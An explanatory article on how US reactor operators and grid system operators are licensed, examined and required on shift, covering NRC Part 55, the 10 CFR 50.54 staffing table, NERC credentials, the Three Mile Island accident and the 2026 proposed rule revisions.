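# Licensed operators and minimum staffing rules in reactor and grid control rooms

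## What do control-room operators do, and what does the law require of them?

Control-room operators run nuclear reactors and high-voltage electricity grids in real time. They monitor the equipment on displays, respond to alarms, and make or order changes to keep it within safe limits. Many countries legally require them to be qualified. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for nuclear safety, individually licenses the people who operate the controls of today's power reactors and sets how many of them must be on shift. People in certain grid jobs instead need a certificate from a federally supervised industry body.

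### A shift in a reactor control room

Operators at US nuclear plants commonly work twelve-hour shifts. The incoming crew reads the logs, walks along the panels with the outgoing crew, and takes over. Most plants stay at full power for eighteen months or two years between refuellings, so very little changes on an ordinary shift. The crew monitors the reactor's power, the temperature, pressure and level of the cooling water, the steam flowing to the turbine, and the pumps and backup power supplies needed if something breaks. Much of the work is testing standby equipment and tracking what maintenance staff have taken out of service.

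From the control room, the crew can raise or lower the reactor's power by moving neutron-absorbing rods, start and stop pumps, open and close valves, and shut the reactor down at once. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the government's online text of the NRC rules known as Part 55, defines "controls" as only the apparatus whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. The drive for a control rod is therefore a control, but the switch for a ventilation fan is not.

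The fastest events are over before a person could act, so an automatic protection system inserts the control rods within seconds of a dangerous reading, without anyone's approval. Operators matter most in the slower period that follows, because the fuel still gives off heat after the chain reaction stops (roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power at first) and water must keep reaching it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, the reactor shut itself down about eight seconds into the accident, but a relief valve had stuck open. The crew misread the instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

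A reactor operator works at the control panels and holds an NRC licence to manipulate the controls. A senior operator is also licensed to direct the reactor operators, and the shift manager and control-room supervisor are normally senior operators. The shift technical advisor is an engineer who helps the crew work out what is happening when the plant behaves abnormally. The NRC created this post after the Three Mile Island accident, and some plants now give it to a senior operator with an engineering background. Other workers, who need no NRC licence, turn valves and check equipment out in the plant on instructions from the control room.

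### A shift in a grid control centre

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. The clearest sign of a mismatch is frequency, which in North America should stay very close to 60 hertz and falls when demand exceeds supply. System operators, who monitor and direct the high-voltage grid, watch frequency, voltages, the flow on each major line, and the spare generating capacity available. Software repeatedly calculates what would happen if any one large line or power plant failed, and much of the operators' job is acting on those results before a failure occurs.

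System operators can tell power plants to raise or lower their output, switch lines in and out of service, and change how much power their area exchanges with its neighbours. As a last resort, they can order utilities to cut off customers.

On the grid too, the first response is automatic. When a large plant fails, the frequency drops almost immediately, and controllers on the other generators react within seconds. Operators then have minutes to act. During the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, more generators would have begun disconnecting automatically. Operators stopped the decline by ordering blackouts, which did serious harm to the people who lost power.

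US rules divide grid work into three functions:

- A balancing authority keeps generation, demand and exchanges with neighbours in balance within its area.
- A transmission operator runs the lines and substations and looks after voltage.
- A reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can direct the other two.

Organisations perform these functions, and one may perform several. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, performs all three. *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), lists the subjects that staff must know for each function. The list for reliability coordinators' staff includes everything on the other two, plus the coordination of whole interconnected grids.

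### Four legal devices

A legal requirement to "keep people in control" could mean several things. The rules for these control rooms use four kinds of requirement, and each has a gap that another must cover.

A balancing authority must fill its real-time operating posts with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. This requirement does not set the number of posts, since the organisation itself draws up the list that it shows to auditors.

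Nobody may perform the function of a reactor operator without an NRC licence, and a plant's owner may not let unlicensed people manipulate the controls. The regulations (eCFR) allow a few narrow exceptions, such as a trainee who works under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator. This kind of rule applies only when somebody acts, so it does not by itself require anyone to be in the control room.

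A site with a single reactor in operation needs at least two senior operators and two reactor operators on shift. NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a guidance document for the agency's staff, traces this minimum to the studies that followed the Three Mile Island accident. Before then, a senior operator only had to be at the plant or readily available on call.

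An operator or senior operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. This duty is older than the staffing minimum; the same NRC guidance lists it among the few requirements that applied before the accident. It is also the most direct obstacle to remote operation, in which people at another site control or supervise the plant.

Whether a rule sets the number of operators or their location matters when someone proposes to relax it. A company that wants a smaller crew needs relief from the required number and may accept the other rules. If a company wants to run ten distant reactors from one control centre, the obstacle is the location rule, even if the company plans to employ plenty of licensed people.

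### Who makes the rules

The reactor rules rest on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 107, a short provision printed in the U.S. Code's *Operators’ licenses*, requires the Commission to set uniform conditions for licensing individuals as operators, determine their qualifications, issue their licences, and suspend those licences for violations when it sees fit. The Commission was originally the Atomic Energy Commission, and the NRC took over its regulatory work in 1975. Section 107 doesn't set staffing numbers or specify where anyone must be. The regulator added those requirements later.

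The law behind the grid rules is newer. In August 2003, when compliance with grid reliability standards was largely voluntary, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under this section, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets and transmission, certifies one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC, a non-profit corporation, in 2006. A standard becomes binding only when FERC approves it. FERC can send a draft back or order NERC to address a problem, but it does not write the standards. According to NERC, its board adopted the current version of the rule on credentials in May 2018, and FERC approved it that November.

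Enforcement also differs between reactors and the grid. The NRC can act against a plant's owner and can also suspend the licence of an individual operator who broke a rule. NERC's credentials standard applies only to the organisation, which must prove with work schedules and certificate numbers that certified people filled its posts. NERC and its regional bodies check that evidence.

### Does the Atomic Energy Act assume a human operator?

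Under the Act, an operator almost certainly has to be a human being. The Act defines an operator as "any individual who manipulates the controls" of a facility, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal law. The same list of definitions includes a broader term, "person", which covers corporations, partnerships and government agencies as well as individuals, but Congress did not use it to define operators.

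The NRC's regulations fit that reading. An applicant must pass a medical examination, and under eCFR's *Licenses* the holder cannot transfer a licence to anyone else. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a near precedent, the federal appeals court for patent cases held that an AI system cannot be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an individual and the word ordinarily means a human being. That ruling does not settle what "individual" means in the Atomic Energy Act, but it would be surprising if a court read the word there to include software.

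Section 107 requires the Commission to license the individuals who operate reactors, but it does not require a plant's owner to have any licensed operators. Read literally, it does not count software that moves a control rod as an "operator", so it neither licenses nor forbids such software. In section 215, the grid statute, the "operators" of the power system are mainly companies. The description of a system operator as an individual comes from NERC's glossary. In both industries, the requirement to staff control rooms with people comes from rules below the level of statute, which a regulator can change without a new act of Congress.

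The NRC is now changing its own rules. In guidance on requests for smaller crews, it had already acknowledged that more automation would probably change the size and make-up of reactor crews. In February 2026, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) listed a revision of Part 55 and two new sets of rules, Part 53 for advanced reactors and Part 57 for microreactors and other low-consequence designs. The NRC proposed the revision that September as part of a much larger package, which would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (NRC, 2026) had scheduled the proposal for May and the final rule for 23 November, so the proposal was about four months late. In late October the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under Executive Order 14300, the presidential order behind the package,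 but that rule covers design applications, not operators (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

Even the newest rules, in Part 53, still refer to the operator as a person. For plants whose safety case does not rely on human action to deal with accidents, Part 53 replaces the individual licence with a general one, which eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants to "any individual" employed in a post that may involve the controls. Such a plant must still have enough of these people to monitor its fuelled reactors continually, according to eCFR. Part 53 does let an automated control system take the place of a licensed person in one task. When a reactor adjusts its output to follow demand, one or the other must be able to refuse a request that would threaten safety, according to eCFR.

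Reactor and grid rules are useful to people concerned with AI because they already prohibit running critical machinery without humans, and they specify in enforceable terms who those humans must be, how many are needed, and what only they may do. Proposals to keep humans in control of AI-run infrastructure often leave these questions open and treat the idea as new. The rules were written for equipment failures and human mistakes, not for software that might act against its operators' wishes, so they fit AI imperfectly. But regulators have had decades to learn which duties operators can perform in practice, including on night shifts, and to hear companies argue that they need fewer people.

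## How does a person become a licensed reactor operator, and stay one?

The NRC examines candidates before it issues a first licence, and the company that runs the plant does almost everything else. The company picks the candidates, trains them, retests them every year, and can end a licence by deciding that the holder no longer needs one. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026) gives the rules as they stood in July 2026.

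### From plant worker to applicant

A nuclear plant worker who has spent four years opening valves and checking pumps on instructions from the control room can't apply for an operator's license on her own. Her company must ask the NRC to examine her. It must also certify that she has met the company's requirements and that it needs another operator. This means a person can't qualify first and look for a job afterwards, as an airline pilot can.

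Part 55 sets no minimum for schooling or years of experience. It leaves both to the company, and US plants generally follow industry guidelines that the NRC accepts. Under these guidelines, a reactor operator needs a high-school diploma and roughly three years of power-plant work, part of it at a nuclear site. An engineer with enough nuclear experience can train directly for a senior licence, while others serve as reactor operators first.

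Training is a full-time job and commonly takes eighteen months to two years. The trainee studies reactor physics and the plant's systems in a classroom, practises in a simulator, and stands watches in the real control room beside a licensed operator. The company can describe this training to the NRC course by course or, more simply, certify that she completed an NRC-approved programme based on a "systems approach to training". In such a programme, instructors analyse the operator's job, work out what trainees must be able to do, teach and test that, and revise the course based on how graduates perform at work.

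Before applying, she must also have carried out at least five significant manipulations of the controls that changed the reactor's reactivity or power. A plant that stays at full power for eighteen months offers few chances to do this, so the rules let trainees use a simulator. The simulator must reproduce her control room's consoles and use the plant's own procedures. For these manipulations, it must also model the fuel most recently loaded into the core, because a reactor responds a little differently after each refuelling.

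A physician examines the applicant, and the company that runs the reactor sends the NRC a certificate of her fitness. The NRC then decides whether her health could impair her work or cause errors that endanger the public. If she does not meet the medical standard, the NRC can still issue a licence with conditions, such as a requirement to wear glasses on duty.

### The written examination and the operating test

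The written examination for reactor operators has 75 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80 percent. Candidates for a senior licence answer another 25 questions and need 80 percent overall and at least 70 percent on the extra questions. These figures come from NUREG-1021, the NRC's manual of examination standards. Part 55 contains no pass marks, but it requires the NRC to use the edition in effect six months before the examination date. The NRC can therefore change much of the examination by revising the manual, without amending the regulation.

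Part 55 does specify the exam topics. It lists fourteen for operators, including reactor theory, control and safety systems, emergency procedures and radiation monitoring. Senior operators face seven more, including the limits in the plant's licence and the choice of procedures in an emergency. The questions must reflect the plant where the candidate will work, so examiners draw on that plant's training objectives, safety analysis, operating procedures and filed reports on past events.

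A new kind of reactor has no established question bank. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, an informal summary with no legal force, describes how a company would build one. The company's staff first analyse every task that operators perform in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. They then list the knowledge and abilities those tasks require, and the examination tests a sample of them. The NRC staff want the list to cover any system important to safe operation, including those that do not directly protect the core. To depart from NUREG-1021, the company must propose its own methods and passing score and explain why the result would be valid, reliable and fair.

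The operating test has two parts. In the simulator, candidates work as a crew through a series of equipment failures that usually builds to a serious accident, and examiners grade each person separately. On the walk through the plant, an examiner asks the candidate to carry out or talk through tasks, some of them far from the control room. The test covers a sample of the thirteen abilities listed in the eCFR. Most are technical, such as interpreting alarms or removing heat after a shutdown. One that a written exam could hardly test is the ability to work within the control-room team so that the crew follows its procedures and stays inside the limits of the plant's licence.

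### Who sets the examination, and who marks it?

The company may write both the written exam and the operating test for its own candidates, but the NRC must approve them before anyone takes them. The company may also supervise and grade the written exam. Part 55 does not authorize it to grade the operating test, so NRC examiners judge how candidates respond when things go wrong. A company can ask the NRC to write both tests and to supervise and grade the written exam, and the NRC can also insist on doing so.

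Callan (1997), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the NRC's commissioners to require companies to prepare the entire initial examination and to supervise and grade the written part. Callan, then the agency's senior staff official, wanted the NRC to keep the power to set examinations itself, partly to stay in practice and partly in case it lost confidence in a company's tests. The rule the NRC adopted in April 1999 made company-written examinations optional.

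A company that has paid a trainee for two years has a conflict of interest, because it wants the trainee to pass and its own staff may write the questions. To guard against this, Part 55 bans compromising an examination, regardless of intent and even if the attempt is caught in time. NRC approval of the questions also helps. The operating test is probably the better protection, since a candidate who has learned to pass a predictable written exam must still perform in front of a federal examiner.

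Nationally, about nine in ten candidates pass the NRC examination, and in some years rather more. Companies drop weak trainees during the course and normally hold a practice examination before the real one, so those who take the NRC examination are the ones their employers expect to pass. The pass rate therefore doesn't show that the examination is easy, and it excludes trainees who left the course before taking it.

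Someone who fails can apply again after two months. After a second refusal the wait is six months, and after each later refusal it is two years. The company has to explain what extra training the candidate has received, and the NRC may excuse her from a part she has already passed. The NRC may also waive some or all of the testing for a person with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, provided she has learned the new plant's procedures.

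### Why a licence covers one plant

When the candidate passes, the NRC issues a licence that names her plant. It does not let her operate a reactor anywhere else, even one of similar design under the same owner. It may not cover every control at her own plant, since some senior operators are licensed only to handle fuel. But one licence can name several reactors, usually near-identical units on the same site.

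The restriction exists because the NRC's tests have established only that she knows one plant's layout, alarms and procedures, and can use them under pressure in a copy of its control room. Even reactors built to the same basic design may differ in their pumps, displays and emergency procedures, so an operator acting from habit could take the wrong action.

An operator's licence also ends when she leaves the company. It therefore gives her weaker professional standing than a doctor's or lawyer's licence, which survives a change of employer. The NRC expects licensed operators to put safety ahead of production, but if the company dismisses her for doing so, she loses her licence along with her job. Federal law offers some protection by prohibiting retaliation against nuclear workers who raise safety concerns, but her licence still depends on her employer.

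### Keeping the licence

An operator's licence lasts six years. For her to renew it, her company must show that she has done the job competently and safely, has completed her retraining, and is still needed. The NRC also looks at any violations or reprimands in her file. If she applies at least thirty days before the licence expires, it stays valid until the NRC decides.

Licensed operators must keep retraining, which the rules call requalification, in cycles of no more than two years, each followed promptly by the next. They must pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each cycle. The company normally writes, runs and grades these tests under a programme that the NRC has approved, but the NRC can ask for copies or give the tests itself. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, plants needed special permission to exceed the two-year limit.

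After an operator is licensed, the federal examiner who watched her in the simulator may never test her again. From then on, the NRC checks the company's programme rather than every operator who goes through it. This is a sensible use of a limited number of examiners, but it means that ten years into the job, the evidence of her competence comes mostly from her employer.

The standard retraining programme includes 27 control-room operations and failures, according to eCFR. Crews practise twelve of them every year, including start-ups, cooling-water leaks and loss of electrical power, and the other fifteen every two years. One of the fifteen is the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, so crews rehearse taking over when the automation is at fault. Plants may use a simulator for anything they can't do on the real reactor. The NRC may instead approve a programme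 based on the systems approach, so not every plant has to follow the list exactly.

The licence holder must also keep working at the controls, for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in every calendar quarter. A shift counts only if she fills and takes responsibility for a post that requires a licence under the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits attached to its licence), so observing the crew is not enough.

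A full-time operator meets this requirement within a few weeks. It matters more for managers and instructors who hold licences but mostly work elsewhere. If they fall short, they must spend 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a complete tour of the plant, before they can resume licensed duties. The rule counts only time in the post, so an operator could satisfy it during a quiet quarter without changing the reactor's power, and would have to rely on the simulator to maintain those skills. A plant with fewer required posts would also have fewer qualifying shifts to share among its licence holders.

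### Health, alcohol and drugs

A licensed operator sees a physician every two years. If she develops a permanent physical or mental condition that means she no longer meets the medical standard, her employer must notify the NRC within thirty days of learning of the diagnosis, and can request a conditional licence at the same time. Because the employer has the duty to report, it depends on her to be frank with its doctors about a condition that could make her lose her job.

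A licensed operator may not drink alcohol inside the plant's protected area, on or off shift. She may not use, possess or sell illegal drugs anywhere, and she may not work under the influence of prescription or over-the-counter medicines that could impair her work. She must also take part in the plant's drug and alcohol testing under Part 26, the NRC's fitness-for-duty rules. A plant can set stricter test limits than the federal ones.

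Those rules may soon change. In the summer of 2026 the NRC proposed replacing detailed security and fitness-for-duty requirements with a performance-based framework, according to Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). Plants under construction must now have the full programme in place before nuclear fuel arrives on site. The proposal would move that deadline to the first loading of fuel into the reactor, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Part 55 requires operators to take part in whatever testing programme Part 26 prescribes, so the NRC could change their testing without changing their licences.

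### Breaking the conditions

The NRC can suspend, modify or revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, for violating a rule or licence condition, for drug offences, or for any conduct that it considers a hazard to safe operation. The last ground lets the agency remove an operator for dangerous behaviour that no rule prohibits. Operators must also report any felony conviction to the NRC within thirty days.

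Besides taking away a licence, the NRC can seek fines through the courts. Wilfully violating many of the rules in Part 55, including the ban on compromising examinations, is also a crime.

Serious action against individual operators appears to be uncommon. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, according to *Up & Atom*, a blog on nuclear regulation by the law firm Morgan Lewis. That total covers companies and individuals in medicine and industry as well as at power plants, so reactor operators can account for only part of it. The low numbers could be because operators behave well or because companies deal with problems before the NRC hears of them.

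The NRC keeps a file on each operator, with applications, examination results and medical status. It may share these details with law enforcement, other agencies and plant management without the operator's consent (PRIA, *NRC Updates Records for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Licenses*, 2026). It destroys the file ten years after the operator's last licence ends. In May 2026 the NRC proposed adding people licensed under Part 53 to the same system.

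### Changes the NRC has already made

For many years, trainees had to pass a separate national test of generic fundamentals before they could take their own plant's examination. It covered reactor physics, heat transfer and how common components such as pumps and valves work. By February 2026, the NRC had included this material in the plant examination. Part 55 already listed reactor theory and heat transfer among the topics for that examination, so the subject matter stayed the same.

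The change gives the company one fewer test date and one fewer paper to manage. But candidates no longer have to pass a separate theory test, which had forced them all to know the theory. In the combined paper of 75 questions, good marks on procedures and systems can make up for poor marks on physics. Whether that matters depends on how often operators need to reason from first principles. Written procedures cover most foreseeable accidents, but the crew at Three Mile Island made mistakes partly because they did not understand what the water in their reactor was doing.

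The NRC also now grades mistakes in the operating test more closely by their importance for safety. This looks like a clear improvement, since a candidate who overlooks a minor step should not fare as badly as one who disables emergency cooling. The agency can also share examiners across the country more efficiently. It did not have to rewrite Part 55 to make any of these changes.

### The September 2026 proposal

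The NRC announced its pending revision of Part 55 on 11 September 2026. The revision is titled *Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight* (docket NRC-2025-1138, Federal Register document 2026-19568). The executive order behind it directs the agency to focus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

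The package would affect eight parts of the NRC's regulations, from radiation protection to spent fuel storage and including Part 55, according to a planning list from April, HPS (2026). (HPS is the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety.) The promised flexibility in licensing control-room staff is one line in a list of ten changes that gHale reported from the NRC's announcement. The package's stated aims were to remove outdated requirements, match rules more closely to risk and give companies more freedom in how they comply. It would apply to both existing and new plants.

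That short description does not identify which sections of Part 55 would change. An earlier plan gives some idea of what the NRC's staff have wanted. The NRC describes four changes that the staff had put to the commissioners in a previous rulemaking:

- The definition of a plant-specific simulator would cover reactors still under construction.
- A company could declare that its simulator meets the definition before it finishes building the plant.
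- While construction continued, candidates could take an alternative to the walk through the plant.
- The NRC could waive some examination requirements at sites with several units of the same design.

The September package may include some or all of these, but the NRC's summary does not settle the matter.

All four changes address a problem for new plants, which need licensed operators before they first load fuel. The current rules assume that candidates can walk through a finished plant and that the simulator can copy a finished control room. The builders of Vogtle units 3 and 4 in Georgia needed to start examining operators before their control-room design was complete, so they asked the NRC to approve an interim simulator. Part 55 already allows such approvals case by case, and the first two changes would make them routine.

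The walk-through is harder to replace because it shows whether a candidate can find a valve in a real building and explain what it does. Drawings or a virtual model may leave out a locked door or a ladder. A cautious version of the rule would therefore have operators complete the walk-through once the plant exists. Waivers seem less troubling for units that are truly identical. Part 55 already permits waivers for people with experience at a comparable plant, and the earlier plan would extend that idea to sites with several reactors.

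None of the four would lower the standard for an operator at a finished single-reactor plant, but a broader reading of "flexibility" could. The strongest safeguards against lax licensing are NRC approval of the exam questions, the operating test in front of a federal examiner, and the annual retest. Changing any of these would matter far more than redefining a simulator.

Companies have reason to want relief. The NRC estimates that the paperwork under Part 55 takes 171,299 hours a year across 94 respondents, according to PRIA's *NRC Renews Nuclear License Paperwork*. That is about 1,800 hours each, or roughly the work of one full-time employee. The burden is modest for a large plant with hundreds of staff, but it would be considerable for a company hoping to run a small reactor with a handful of people. Such a plant would presumably have fewer licences to manage, though.

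PRIA lists the comment period as ending on 9 November 2026. That left the NRC only two weeks to consider the comments and finish the text before the planned date for the final rule, and it does not appear to have met that date. Morgan Lewis covered two other final rules from October and November, one on using data from government reactor projects and one on contested hearings, but not this one.

As of early December, candidates still qualify under the existing version of Part 55. One minor section is due to lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. Under that section, an interpretation of Part 55 binds the NRC only if the agency's general counsel wrote it or the commissioners specifically authorised it in writing.

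## How many licensed people must be on shift, and who may touch the controls?

A site with one operating reactor must have four licensed people on shift, and at least two of them must be in the control room. Both requirements come from section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, which also limits who may touch the controls. Every power reactor's licence automatically includes these conditions, so a plant that runs short of operators breaches its licence. At newer plants with a combined licence to build and operate, the staffing conditions apply only after the NRC finds that the completed plant meets its acceptance criteria, according to the NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*.

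### The rules, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (i) contains the ban on letting unlicensed people manipulate the controls.

Much of the equipment that does not legally count as a control can still change the reactor's power. For example, if a worker opens a valve that sends colder water to the reactor, the chain reaction usually speeds up, because colder water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively. Paragraph (j) lets unlicensed people operate such equipment, but only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The operator can refuse, or tell the worker to wait until she is ready.

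Paragraph (k) requires a licensed person to remain at the controls. Under NRC guidance in place since February 1976, the operator must stay where she can see the panels and reach the controls, and she can't leave for an office or a kitchen until a colleague takes over.

Paragraph (l) requires the company to designate senior operators to direct the licensed operators. A plant manager without a licence can decide that the plant should return to full power today, but a senior operator must direct the operators who raise the power.

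Paragraph (m) begins with the rule that applied before the Three Mile Island accident. It let the senior operator be on call during steady operation, but required one at the plant for start-ups, refuelling, and recovery from an unplanned shutdown or a large drop in power. For power reactors, stricter requirements now override it:

- The site must have enough licensed people on each shift to meet a table of minimum numbers.
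- Whenever any reactor contains fuel, a senior operator on site must be responsible for overall plant operation. If nobody is licensed on every fuelled reactor there, the site needs two or more senior operators who cover them all between them.
- While a reactor is operating, a senior operator licensed for it must be in the control room at all times, in addition to the person at the controls.
- When workers load or move fuel in the core, a senior operator must supervise them directly and have no other duties. A licence limited to fuel handling is enough for this job.

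The control room of a one-reactor plant could therefore legally have just two people in it. The other senior operator and reactor operator must be on site but may be inspecting equipment or taking a meal break.

### The staffing table

The table below gives the minimum number of senior operators, then the minimum number of reactor operators. It comes from *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator Staffing Requirements*, a 2005 manual for NRC reviewers.

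| Reactors operating | One reactor on site | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, two control rooms | Three reactors, three control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5, or 2 + 4 if the two share a control room | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

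A reactor counts as operating unless it is in cold shutdown or refuelling, so a hot reactor that is producing no electricity still needs the larger crew. If somebody falls ill, the plant's technical specifications typically allow the crew to stay below the minimum for up to two hours, provided the company starts looking for a replacement at once.

Two running reactors need five licensed people on shift if they share a control room, seven if they have separate control rooms on the same site, and eight if they are on separate sites. In a shared room, the requirement stays at five even when one reactor shuts down.

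The saving makes sense if one supervisor and one spare operator can help whichever reactor is in trouble, but less sense if both reactors are in trouble at once. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, reactors that shared control rooms lost power together after the tsunami. The following year, the NRC asked US plants to assess whether they had enough staff for an accident affecting every reactor on a site.

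The table covers up to three reactors, with no more than two per control room. A company that wants to run six small reactors from one room therefore has to seek an exemption under these rules. The table also covers only licensed operators. Separate rules cover fire brigades and emergency response, according to the NRC's *Issue 175*, a review of shift staffing.

The shift technical advisor does not appear in the table either. In 1986 the NRC encouraged companies to combine this post with one of the required senior operator posts. A one-reactor plant that does this can manage with four people instead of five. But in an accident, the same person may have to help direct the crew and also check whether the crew has misunderstood the problem.

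### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Suppose a plant's operating limits forbid connecting two separate electrical supplies, but connecting them is the only way to power a cooling pump. Paragraph (x) allows the crew to connect them if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no obvious alternative within the licence would give adequate or equivalent protection.

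At least one licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. A plant manager without a senior operator's licence can't approve it. The crew doesn't have to wait for the NRC, but the plant must then notify the agency, normally within an hour. Once a plant has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler, who looks after its used fuel, may approve a departure instead.

This gives one person on a night shift a great deal of discretion, and I'd be wary of any version without it.

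Nobody writing a licence can foresee every accident, and a crew that had to telephone for permission might lose the minutes it needed.

A separate clause covers national security emergencies, which only Congress or the President can establish. During such an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence to meet objectives that the national command authority has designated through the NRC. The clause does not repeat the requirement for a senior operator's approval.

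### What the crew misread at Three Mile Island

The staffing numbers followed the Three Mile Island accident, but the crew there was not unusually small. When the accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the damaged reactor had two senior operators and two reactor operators on duty, the same number the table now requires at a one-reactor site. One of the senior operators, the shift supervisor, was also responsible for the neighbouring reactor. The other was in the turbine building, where workers were trying to clear a blocked water-treatment unit.

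The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and the relief valve opened to let steam out. It should have closed within seconds. A light on the panel went out, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed.

As pressure fell, emergency pumps began injecting water automatically. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor, so the crew relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was rising. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because pressure would then be hard to control, so they cut back the emergency water within about five minutes. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressuriser, while coolant escaped through the open valve above it.

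More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell far behind. High temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve were a sign of a leak, but the valve had leaked slightly before the accident, so the crew was used to high readings. Later the crew switched off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking because of steam in the water, and the core soon began to overheat. At 6:22 an operator closed a backup valve in the same line as the relief valve, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift.

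A fifth operator with the same training would probably have made the same mistake. The late discovery suggests that the crew needed someone to look at the readings afresh, a job the NRC later gave to the shift technical advisor.

### From the investigations to the 1983 rule

In October 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor failure into a serious accident, but it also blamed poor training, unclear procedures and a confusing control room. A similar failure had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and operators also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was unharmed. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote warnings that never reached the Three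 Mile Island crew.

The commission's recommendations for operators focused on accredited training, simulator practice and better control rooms. An NRC task force recommended the shift technical advisor role and wanted plants to relieve shift supervisors of paperwork so they could oversee the crew. In July 1980 the NRC sent plants interim staffing numbers and limits on overtime.

The NRC proposed a permanent rule on 30 August 1982, and the commissioners approved it on 28 April 1983. By then the NRC had written most of the rule's substance into individual plants' technical specifications, so it expected the rule to have little effect on those plants, according to the NRC's *Task I.A Operating Personnel*. The rule took effect on 1 January 1984. The NRC's *Task HF1 Staffing and Qualifications* assigned compliance checks to resident inspectors, who are NRC staff based at the plants.

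The rule raised the minimum staffing numbers and required a senior operator to be in the control room whenever a reactor is operating. Given where the Three Mile Island crew was when the accident began, the second change may have mattered more.

### How far did the numbers rest on analysis?

The numbers seem to come more from expert judgement than from calculation. The NRC's 2005 manual traces them to a "margin of safety" policy of having enough people to operate the plant safely, plus one more in case something happens to one of them. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not establish how many people are enough to operate the plant safely.

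The NRC also had a separate task to determine the minimum appropriate shift crew. It said this work would consider the staff needed for operation, maintenance and technical support in each state of the plant. Since the NRC still needed this task, it probably had not derived its existing minimum from such a study.

According to *Technical basis for staffing levels at nuclear power plants*, the NRC later re-examined the minimum staffing numbers because new regulations had increased the demands on shift staff, and some plants that met the minimum still had problems that could be attributed to staffing levels. Nobody had systematically examined how many unlicensed staff a shift needed, either.

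The required numbers are also based on a large water-cooled reactor. They could be too high or too low for the designs that Part 53 covers, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). Companies usually argue that they are too high, but a new plant could need more people if, for example, its operators had to handle fuel or do maintenance while running several reactors.

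The table is still useful because an inspector can walk into a plant at any hour, count the licensed people, and know whether it complies. A minimum based on a careful study of each plant would be more accurate, but the regulator would have to check the study as well as the crew.

The table could change soon, because the September 2026 package also covers Part 50, which contains the staffing rules, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. But gHale's list of ten changes doesn't mention smaller shifts. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's planning site, gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

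### How many licence holders does one reactor need?

A plant would need 17 licensed people to keep four on shift around the clock, if each worked 40 hours on shift every week of the year. A week has 168 hours, so four posts require 672 hours of work.

Nobody can do that, because operators also train and take time off. Suppose each spends eight weeks a year in training and five off for leave, public holidays or sickness. That leaves 39 weeks on shift, or 1,560 hours, which averages 30 hours a week over the full year. Dividing 672 by 30 gives 22.4, so the plant needs 23 licence holders, or 24 if it organises them into six complete crews of four.

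The NRC's review criteria for large reactors call for enough licensed people to fill at least five shift rotations, which means 20 people at a one-reactor plant. Each would average 33.6 hours a week on shift, or about 1,750 hours a year. Eight weeks of training a year would bring the average to about 40 hours a week and leave almost no room for holidays, so a plant with only 20 licence holders would depend on overtime.

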